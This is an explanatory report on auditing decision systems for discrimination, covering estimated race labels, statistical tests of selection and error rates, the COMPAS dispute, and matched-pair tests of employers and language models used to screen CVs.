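The bureau used such estimates in discrimination cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013, but critics doubted that the estimates could support penalties. The bureau has since abandoned disparate impact, while insurance regulators are moving toward it. Regulators contemplate the use of estimated race in both a draft testing framework in Colorado and guidance in New York (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*).

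### Labels judged by observers

Some records list a person's race as someone else perceived it, as US census takers did until 1950. Such labels depend partly on the observer. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite evidence that mortgage lenders are more likely to contradict an applicant's own description of their race when the two are of different races, and that some highway patrol officers may have misrecorded drivers' race to conceal bias.

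Perceived race can still be the better measure for some purposes. For example, a recruiter who discriminates after seeing a photograph is reacting to the race they perceive. An auditor who relies on observers should have several people label each photograph independently, without knowing who was selected, and report how often the labels differ.

### How wrong labels hide a disparity

Suppose a system selects 60% of group X and 45% of group Y, a ratio of 0.75. The groups are the same size, and the auditor's labels are right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to who is selected. The people labelled X are then 80% X and 20% Y, and those labelled Y are 80% Y and 20% X.

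- Measured rate for X: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%
- Measured rate for Y: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%

The measured ratio is 48 / 57 = 0.84, so the system passes. Mixing the groups has reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to 9.

The effect is stronger when one group is small. If there are 900 people in X and 100 in Y, the same error rate means that those labelled Y include 180 members of X and only 80 of Y. The measured ratio rises to 0.93. Xin and colleagues prove a related result for regression, which many lenders and insurers use to compare groups while holding other factors constant. The estimated gaps shrink towards the majority group even when most labels are correct.

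Errors can also exaggerate a gap if they are related to the outcome. Labels that rely on addresses tend to misclassify white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods and Black people in mostly white ones. If the mostly white neighbourhoods are also wealthier, the misclassified white applicants may have worse credit than other white applicants, and the misclassified Black applicants may have better credit than other Black applicants.

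Suppose 60 of 100 people in group X and 45 of 100 in group Y are approved, and 20 from each group are again mislabelled. This time, 6 of the mislabelled X applicants and 13 of the mislabelled Y applicants are approved. The group labelled X now has 60 − 6 + 13 = 67 approvals and the group labelled Y has 45 − 13 + 6 = 38. The ratio falls to 0.57, although the labels are as accurate as before.

Both kinds of error occur in real data. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared seven methods on 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had stated their race. A version of BISG that adds first names overstated the gap between Hispanic and white owners' use of online lenders by more than 40%, while a commercial-style name classifier called NamePrism understated it by about 30%. Three methods, including BISG, got the direction of the Hispanic–Asian gap wrong. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez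 assigned each owner to the single most likely group and had only business postcodes, so an auditor who uses probabilities and home addresses might do better.

### Corrections and bounds

An auditor who knows the error rate can correct the measured gap with simple division, provided the errors are unrelated to the outcome. With two equal groups and labels that are 80% accurate, the measured gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the true one, so dividing 9 points by 0.6 recovers the original 15. The auditor can estimate the error rate by asking a sample of applicants for their race, and can use the same sample to check whether the errors are related to the outcome. If they are, this correction fails.

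*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) introduces BIRDiE, a method that corrects for errors in estimated race that are related to the outcome. It uses differences between surnames among people who live in the same place. In a simplified example, 90% of applicants with one surname are Hispanic, compared with 10% of applicants with another, and a lender approves 50% of the first group and 58% of the second. The Hispanic share differs by 80 points and the approval rate by 8, which implies that the approval rate is 10 points lower for Hispanic applicants than for others.

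In a test on North Carolina voters, BIRDiE reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. But it assumes that surnames are related to the outcome only through race, once location and other recorded facts are taken into account. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that BIRDiE worked well for white, Black and Hispanic business owners but less well for Asian owners, whose surnames also reflect different countries of origin. The assumption would also fail if the software marked some applicants down because of their names, which an auditor may be checking for.

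Calculating bounds on a disparity requires weaker assumptions than estimating a single value. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and colleagues showing that auditors who rely on estimated race can generally determine only a range for the disparity. If the whole range lies below 0.8, the auditor can report a failure with some confidence. If the range includes 0.8, the auditor needs better labels.

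### Small groups, combinations and disability

Estimation works worst for some of the smallest groups. Only 248 of the CFPB's mortgage applicants were American Indian or Alaska Native, and BISG gave 238 of them less than a 10% chance of belonging to that group. To find out how these applicants fared, an auditor has to ask applicants for their race or ethnicity.

Errors accumulate when an auditor estimates more than one characteristic per person. Most common first names belong to one sex at least 95% of the time, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026), so an auditor can often estimate sex fairly well. Graduation dates give a rough idea of age. If the sex label is right 95% of the time and the age label 90%, and the errors are independent, both are right for about 86% of people. Combining characteristics also quickly makes the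 groups smaller. If 30 of the hospital's 300 female applicants are over 55, a single interview changes their selection rate by more than 3 percentage points.

Disability is even harder to identify, because names and addresses reveal almost nothing about it and US employers generally may not ask about it before making a job offer. Applicants may also fear that disclosing it will count against them. Even with complete records, a single rate for all disabled applicants could mislead, because it would average across different disabilities. A timed game, for example, may be no obstacle to a deaf applicant but a serious one to someone with a tremor.

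### Using sensitive data in the European Union

EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other matters. Disability generally counts as health data. Age and sex are not on the list, so a company can use them under the ordinary rules.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let vendors of high-risk systems process this sensitive data where strictly necessary for the bias checks they had to run on their data. The provision did not cover deployers, such as the hospital, or systems outside the high-risk class.

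The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the vendors and deployers of other AI systems. The European Commission had proposed a looser standard for using the data, but legislators restored "strict necessity", according to Cooley. The extension allows testing for bias but does not require it. Vendors of high-risk systems can already rely on Article 4a, although their duty to look for bias does not apply until December 2027.

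A company that uses the permission must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
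- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have sufficed.

The fourth condition could obstruct external audits. A company might argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not another party, but Article 4a leaves this unclear. It also gives no permission to uninvited auditors. The deletion rule protects applicants but may prevent a second auditor from checking the first one's calculations.

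The privacy objection is that records of people's ethnic origin and health can leak or be used to discriminate, and that a wider permission will create more of them. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that this use of data remain strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to strong safeguards, as National Law Review reported. The regulation's preamble, however, states that detecting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. A company without ethnicity data may never notice that its software disadvantages an ethnic group through a proxy such as a postcode. That is a good reason to collect some sensitive data, but it does not justify a permanent file on every applicant. A company could often ask a sample of applicants for this information, keep their answers away from recruiters and delete them after the test.

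## Calculating a disparity and deciding whether it is real

An auditor who has the decision and group label for each applicant can calculate selection rates in minutes, but interpreting them is harder. A gap between groups may come from how the system works or only from who happened to apply that year, and some gaps that pass the four-fifths rule are clearly not due to chance. If the organisation later learns the outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, the auditor can also compare how often the system was wrong about each group. These comparisons often lead to different conclusions, and sometimes no realistic system could treat the groups equally on every measure.

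### The size of a gap and the role of chance

Suppose a system selects a share s₁ of the n₁ applicants in its most selected group, and a share s₂ of the n₂ applicants in another group. If p is the share it selects from the two groups combined, then:

Impact ratio = s₂ ÷ s₁

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The second formula is the pooled two-sample z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to each job in the pymetrics data. Its denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance would typically produce if the system selected from both groups at the same underlying rate. In that case, z would be 1.96 or more in either direction about 5% of the time. Auditors conventionally call a gap that large statistically significant.

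The rates depend partly on luck, because they depend on who happened to apply. This is true even though the records cover every applicant and most scoring software gives the same form the same score every time. Another year would have brought different people, and the rates would have moved a little even if the software had not changed.

The p-value in this table is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

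| Applicants | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 160 (37.5%) | 0.75 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| 56 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 40,000 | 10,000 of 20,000 (50%) | 9,400 of 20,000 (47%) | 0.94 | 6.0 | 2 in a billion |

In the top row, the system selects 260 of 560 people, so p is 0.464. The standard error is √[0.464 × 0.536 × (1/400 + 1/160)], or 0.0467. Dividing the gap of 0.125 by the standard error gives 2.7.

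With 560 applicants, the auditor should report that the disparity is large and hard to explain by chance, and start looking for its cause. The test makes an underlying ratio of 1.0 implausible, but it does not prove that the ratio is below 0.8. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying ratios reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 0.60 to 0.94.

With 56 applicants, the ratio is the same but the interval runs from 0.37 to 1.52, so the auditor can't conclude much either way. Reporting this result as "no significant disparity" could mislead readers, because an audit this small would miss a real gap of this size more than six times in seven. If the rates held steady, the gap would become significant at about 300 applicants. When the auditor needs more data, the Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 2024) allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

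With 40,000 applicants, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, but it is only three percentage points and the four-fifths rule would not flag it. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still be an adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". At group X's rate, 600 more people from group Y would have passed. Whether that matters in practice is a judgement about what those people lost and how easily the organisation could have avoided it. The auditor should report the gap and leave that judgement open, rather than recording a pass.

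The ratio measures only the size of a gap, while z also depends on how many people applied, so neither can replace the other. The US agencies relied mainly on the ratio. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers on the 1978 Guidelines, explains that when an employer selects few people, a significance test will often fail to confirm even a large real difference.

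### Small numbers and many comparisons

The z-test approximates chance variation with a bell curve, which works poorly when very few people are selected. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.67. There are 27,405 ways to choose four people from these 30. Of those, 4,845 include no women and 11,400 include exactly one. If the employer had chosen at random, women would therefore have got one job or none 59% of the time. The EEOC likewise considers the numbers too small to show an adverse impact.

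The two tests can give noticeably different p-values. If 10 men and 10 women apply and the employer hires five men and no women, the z-test gives 1% and the exact test 3%.

The EEOC also describes a check that needs no statistical test. It looks at whether hiring one different person would reverse which group has the higher selection rate. For example, if an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), the ratio of the selection rates is 0.75. If one job had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies consider it generally inappropriate to take action in such a case. But if the lower rate persists over time, they treat it as an adverse impact, even at a small employer.

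An audit of hundreds of jobs will find some statistically significant gaps by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests to keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For the 772 pymetrics positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, the correction would require a z of about 4, which real gaps in jobs with few applicants would rarely reach.

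Bommasani and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Suppose an auditor tests five jobs and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, as here.
2. Give each one its own limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. Here it is 0.028.
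4. Flag that job and every job before it.

The auditor flags three jobs, but would have flagged four without a correction and one with Bonferroni's. On average, no more than about 5% of the jobs flagged this way should be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or positively correlated.

In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the share of positions that failed for Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%, so chance could explain most of those failures. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may matter as much to a regulator, which can choose which employers to investigate. That is reasonable when a complaint concerns one job, because the regulator then makes only one comparison.

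Small groups can also distort the benchmark. *The Rules of the City of New York* gives an example of an audit under the city's hiring law that divides 168 applicants into 14 combinations of sex and race. One group contains four men, three of whom score above the median. Their 75% rate ties for the highest, so it becomes the benchmark for every other group. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the benchmark would have been 100% and every other group's ratio would have been about a quarter lower. An auditor can guard against this by also comparing each group's rate with that of a large group whose rate is stable.

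### Rejections, scores and thresholds

An impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The EEOC gives the example of a rule against applicants with arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, which is well above the four-fifths threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The size of z is the same whether the auditor counts selections or rejections, because the gap is six percentage points either way. If figures like these came from national data, the EEOC would treat the rule as having an adverse impact.

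The four-fifths rule is a very weak test for a system that approves nearly everyone. If the most selected group passes 96% of the time, another group fails the rule only when its pass rate drops below 76.8%, at which point the system rejects its members almost six times as often. For a very selective job, comparing rejection rates can obscure a disparity instead. Selection rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.5, while the rejection rates of 98% and 99% look almost equal. Comparing rates of the rarer outcome is usually more informative, but an auditor can easily report both comparisons.

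Many systems give each person a score, and the organisation chooses the cutoff. In this example, 100 men and 100 women apply.

| Pass mark | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |

The software and the applicants are the same in every row, so an auditor needs to know the pass mark to calculate a selection rate from the scores. A vendor's audit may be a poor guide to the results of a customer that uses a stricter pass mark. Pymetrics recommended people who scored above 0.5, and Bommasani and colleagues used that threshold to calculate their ratios. But some of its customers divided the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others used five tiers. If an employer interviewed only the top tier, its ratio could have been quite different.

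For tools that score applicants, New York's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the example above, the median falls at the pass mark of 60, so the city's method gives a ratio of 1.00. An employer who interviewed only people scoring 90 or more could publish that ratio while selecting three men for every woman. The method can also overstate a disparity. If 60% of men and 40% of women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.67, but an employer who rejects only the lowest scorers might pass 92% of men and 88% of women, a ratio of 0.96.

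The city had first considered using the average score, which can hide a disparity. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* gives an example in which all the men score about 50, while the women score about 25 or about 75. Both groups average 50, but nearly everyone in the top 20% is a woman. Switching to the median doesn't help, since about half of each group still scores above 50. An auditor needs the employer's actual pass mark or the list of people it took forward.

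### Comparing mistakes

Selection rates do not measure whether the system's decisions were correct. Once true outcomes are available, an auditor can also compare errors between groups. For a tool that flags people as likely to commit another crime, the main measures are as follows.

- The *base rate* is the share of a group that goes on to reoffend.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people the tool flags among those who do not reoffend.
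- The *false negative rate* is the share of people the tool fails to flag among those who do reoffend.
- *Predictive value* is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- *Calibration* means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to.

Calibration does not guarantee equal predictive value across groups. Suppose that in both groups, 50% of people who score 6 reoffend and 80% of people who score 9 do. The tool's predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend, would be 65% in group X, where it flags equal numbers of people with each score, and 55% in group Y, where it flags five people who score 6 for every one who scores 9.

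The meaning of "positive" depends on the prediction. In criminal justice it usually means "will reoffend", so a false positive hurts the person being assessed. In lending it may mean "will repay", in which case a false negative hurts the applicant. An audit report has to state which outcome it counts as positive.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, which rates defendants from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined scores from Broward County, Florida, where the authorities used them mainly to decide whether to hold defendants before trial. ProPublica got the scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high,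 as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk rating | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

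The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, as the bottom row of the table suggests. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, the company accused ProPublica of choosing statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates. Other researchers found that COMPAS satisfied calibration.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by combining medium and high scores. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores, as the company preferred, made the disparity larger, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high-risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found a significant imbalance at a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold also misses more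 people who reoffend, and the estimates Chouldechova cites put the cost of a missed reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm.

In ProPublica's own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. Yet its response also mistakenly states that the white defendants were the more likely to reoffend. ProPublica inferred this from the fact that a higher-risk rating multiplied the odds of a new arrest, compared with each group's base rate, by 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. White defendants with higher scores were still less likely to reoffend because their group's base rate was lower.

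### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had calculated their main figures correctly from the same data. Chouldechova showed that the two standards could not both hold, using an identity that links the four quantities:

False positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × (1 − false negative rate)

The identity follows from counting people. For example, groups X and Y each have 1,000 people, with a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both. The base rate is 0.5 in X and 0.3 in Y.

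| Step | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags (reoffenders ÷ 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 0.40 | 120 ÷ 700 = 0.17 |

None of these steps uses race, and the tool is equally accurate for both groups by two of the three measures. The false positive rates still differ because group X contains more reoffenders. The tool flags more people in X, and those it flags by mistake come from a smaller number of people who do not reoffend.

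The designer could equalise the error rates instead. If the tool wrongly flagged 280 people in group Y rather than 120, the false positive rate would be 0.40 in both groups. But then only 180 of the 460 people flagged in Y would reoffend, a predictive value of 0.39 against 0.6 in X. The designer could not restore a predictive value of 0.6 by catching more reoffenders, because with 280 people wrongly flagged, that would take 420 correct flags, and group Y has only 300 reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool wrongly flags no one.

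The identity weakens ProPublica's case that unequal error rates prove the tool is biased. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27% instead of 23%. The rate for Black defendants was 45%, so on this calculation the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap. Even so, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be wrongly rated higher-risk.

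It also assumes that the base rates are accurate. If police are quicker to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the data overstate the difference in reoffending, and some ratings of Black defendants count as correct because of the policing. ProPublica quotes researchers who studied another risk score and suspected that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of reoffending. Every figure in the COMPAS table except the higher-risk rating depends on arrests, so changing the measure of fairness would not fix this.

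Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, treat the dispute as a failure to specify the audit's criteria. This is correct but incomplete. An auditor who had named the measure beforehand would have avoided some of the confusion but would still have had to defend the choice.

### When nobody knows what would have happened

Calculating error rates requires knowing the true outcomes, and many organisations know them only for the people they selected. A hospital, for example, never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Outcomes were easier to observe in Broward County because the defendants in ProPublica's data were out of custody for an average of 623 days and so had an opportunity to reoffend.

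Missing outcomes for rejected applicants can hide almost any disparity. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender approves 60 from group X, of whom 57 repay, and 40 from group Y, of whom 38 repay. In both groups, 95% of approved borrowers repay, which looks fair.

But the lender refused 40 people from X and 60 from Y, and its records don't show how many of them would have repaid. Suppose 12 of those refused from X would have. The lender then turned away 12 of X's 69 creditworthy applicants, or 17%. If 6 of those refused from Y would have repaid, it turned away 6 of Y's 44 creditworthy applicants, or 14%. If 36 would have, it turned away 36 of 74, or 49%.

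An auditor can recover some of the missing outcomes. A lender may be able to learn whether people it refused repaid loans they got elsewhere, but those loans may have carried higher interest, which itself makes default more likely. A more reliable method is to accept a small random sample of the people the system would reject. The hospital could interview 20 applicants who scored below 70 at little cost. A lender would lose some money, and a court would have far more trouble justifying releasing defendants at random. Without such evidence, the auditor should report a range for the error rate or state that nobody can calculate it.

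Outcomes can also take years to observe, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. ProPublica needed two years of arrest records, and a mortgage borrower may default much later than that.

### Choosing a measure from the harm

Since the measures conflict, the auditor has to choose which one matters most for the system. A workable rule is to identify who is hurt by a wrong decision and compare the groups among people in that position.

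| Use of the system | Main measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out jobs or interviews | Selection rates | Whether the groups' qualifications differ |
| Singling people out for detention or investigation | False positive rate | Whether a flag means the same for each group |
| Finding people who qualify for help | False negative rate | People who get help they do not need |
| Giving an official a probability to weigh | Calibration | Which group bears more of the mistakes |

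The choice of measure depends on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are used to direct support to people at high risk of reoffending. A high score is then closer to a benefit, and the concern is people the tool wrongly rates as low risk. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a suitable standard for hiring but hard to justify for predicting crime. US employment law also starts by comparing selection rates, and leaves it to the employer to raise differences in qualifications in its defence.

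A difference in error rates does not measure how much harm each error does. Chouldechova's analysis of a simple penalty rule shows how to account for that harm. If a higher-risk rating always meant 30 extra days in jail, the gap of 21 percentage points in false positive rates would mean that Black defendants with no new arrest spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants with no new arrest. The same gap would matter much less if the rating only meant an extra phone call from a supervisor.

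Equalising rates can also make one group worse off without helping the other. In the worked example, the designer equalised the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 160 more people in group Y. A ratio or difference alone would not show this, so an auditor should also publish each group's rates and the number of people each rate is based on.

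## Testing a system from outside by sending it matched cases

Selection rates and error rates come from records of real decisions. An auditor who can only query the system has no such records, but can make up applicants. In a matched-pair test, the auditor writes two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, submits both and compares the answers. If the answers consistently favour one group, the signal must be the cause. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way and call the method a correspondence study. Researchers now apply it to large language models, which some employers use to screen CVs.

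### Testing human employers

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and aimed to send each job four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A recruiter might have noticed two CVs that differed only in the name, so the researchers assigned schools, past jobs and ages at random, which meant these differences would average out.

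Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The impact ratio is 0.92, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold. But as Kline and colleagues point out, an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, however small the average gap.

With up to 1,000 applications per company, the researchers could also compare discrimination between companies. They identified 23 as likely to discriminate against Black applicants, and estimated that the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gaps varied little with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website, which suggests that screening software did not cause the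 differences between companies.

### Testing language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, identical except for a Black or white name. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The researchers ran a similar test for sex on 13 of the models. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

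| Model | Released | Candidates advanced | Race: who did better | Sex: who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | White names, by 2.1 | Men, by 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | No clear gap | Women, by 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | Black names, by 0.6 | Women, by 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | Black names, by 3.0 | Women, by 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
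| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | Black names, by 1.6 | Women, by 0.7 |

GPT-3.5-turbo had almost the same racial gap as the human employers. Gao and colleagues put the employers' gap at 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues report 2.1. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a reversal between generations. A single model is weak evidence about the 2023 generation, but the results for the later models are fairly consistent across eight companies.

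Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

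A result like this is informative only if the test could have found a gap, so the researchers planted disparities of known size in the patient rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less, which is the size at issue in earlier research. They also had only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision. Their evidence makes large name effects unlikely for these models under these conditions, but does not rule out small ones.

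The direction of bias can also depend on what the auditor asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3%. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women in the interview test by Gao and colleagues. However, the versions differed in more than the name, with words such as "decisive" in the men's CVs and "empathetic" in the women's. In a follow-up with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

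*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten published or custom-built bias tests to the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. When the models had to choose between equal candidates, they mostly favoured women, while their free writing tended to follow stereotypes. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, so the study could have missed weak agreement. Even so, a vendor's good score on one such test is poor evidence that its model is less biased than a competitor's.

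### Realistic cases

An audit can miss a gap if its prompts are short and give little detail about the job. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero, as in earlier studies. They then kept that instruction but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

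The interview rates of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 6 to 9 percentage points between Black and white candidates when researchers gave the models details from the technology company Meta. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates, though the models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so it remains unclear why the gaps favoured these candidates.

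These models are no longer current, and the prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their experiment does not show whether newer models behave the same way once an employer adds realistic details. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in a job advert led models to favour non-white candidates, while wording about "cultural fit" had the opposite effect. An auditor should therefore use the deployer's actual instructions and job adverts wherever possible.

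The candidates also need to be close to the pass mark. If the system accepts every test application, the auditor will find no gap, even if the system would treat weaker candidates unequally. A short pilot with CVs of varying quality can show where the system starts rejecting applications.

### What a name signals

A name carries information about social class and familiarity as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could identify the intended race from the test names almost perfectly, but that the social class it inferred also varied with race. A gap in results between names therefore reflects everything the names suggest. This ambiguity may not help an employer in court. Kline and colleagues expect judges to treat a claim that Black-sounding names predict lower productivity as a pretext for discrimination.

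Using many names reduces the risk that one unusual name drives the result. Kline and colleagues had about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex. They found no significant differences between first names within the same combination, which suggests that recruiters were responding mainly to race and sex.

An audit's result can depend on how it signals race. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, indicating race by a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared better off with some of these signals and worse off with others. The study did not cover hiring, but real CVs contain clues other than names, so an auditor who tests only names cannot tell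 whether those clues might change the result.

An employer that removes names before screening would automatically pass a test that varies only names. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 620 CVs that had no names but included community activities and interests that hinted at the candidate's background. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average, though with the faintest hints the figure ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. The suitability scores showed only tiny differences between backgrounds, so a model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily act on it.

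### How many pairs an auditor needs

Only pairs that receive different answers tell the auditor which group the system favours. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. The gap is (b − c) divided by the total number of pairs. Gao and colleagues checked whether it could be due to chance with McNemar's test:

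χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs and finds a gap of 3 percentage points, so b is 30 larger than c. If the system split 90 pairs, with b at 60 and c at 30, the result is 9.3 and the gap is significant. If it split 300 pairs, with b at 165 and c at 135, the result is 2.8 and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

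For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the auditor needs roughly this many pairs:

Pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs the system splits ÷ gap²

| Share of pairs split | Pairs to detect a 3-point gap | Pairs to detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 520 | 4,700 |
| 15% | 1,300 | 11,800 |
| 30% | 2,600 | 23,500 |

In the race test, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two cases in about 6% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 15%. An auditor can estimate this share from a pilot. Matching greatly reduces the number of cases needed. An auditor who instead compared two unrelated groups of applicants, about half of whom got a yes, would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect a 3-percentage-point gap.

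The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Four pairs sent for the same job may not be, so Gao and colleagues checked their results by treating each job posting, rather than each pair, as one observation.

### When the same CV gets different answers

A language model may accept a CV on one run and reject it on the next, sometimes even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The auditor should therefore submit some applications several times unchanged, to measure how much the answers vary by themselves.

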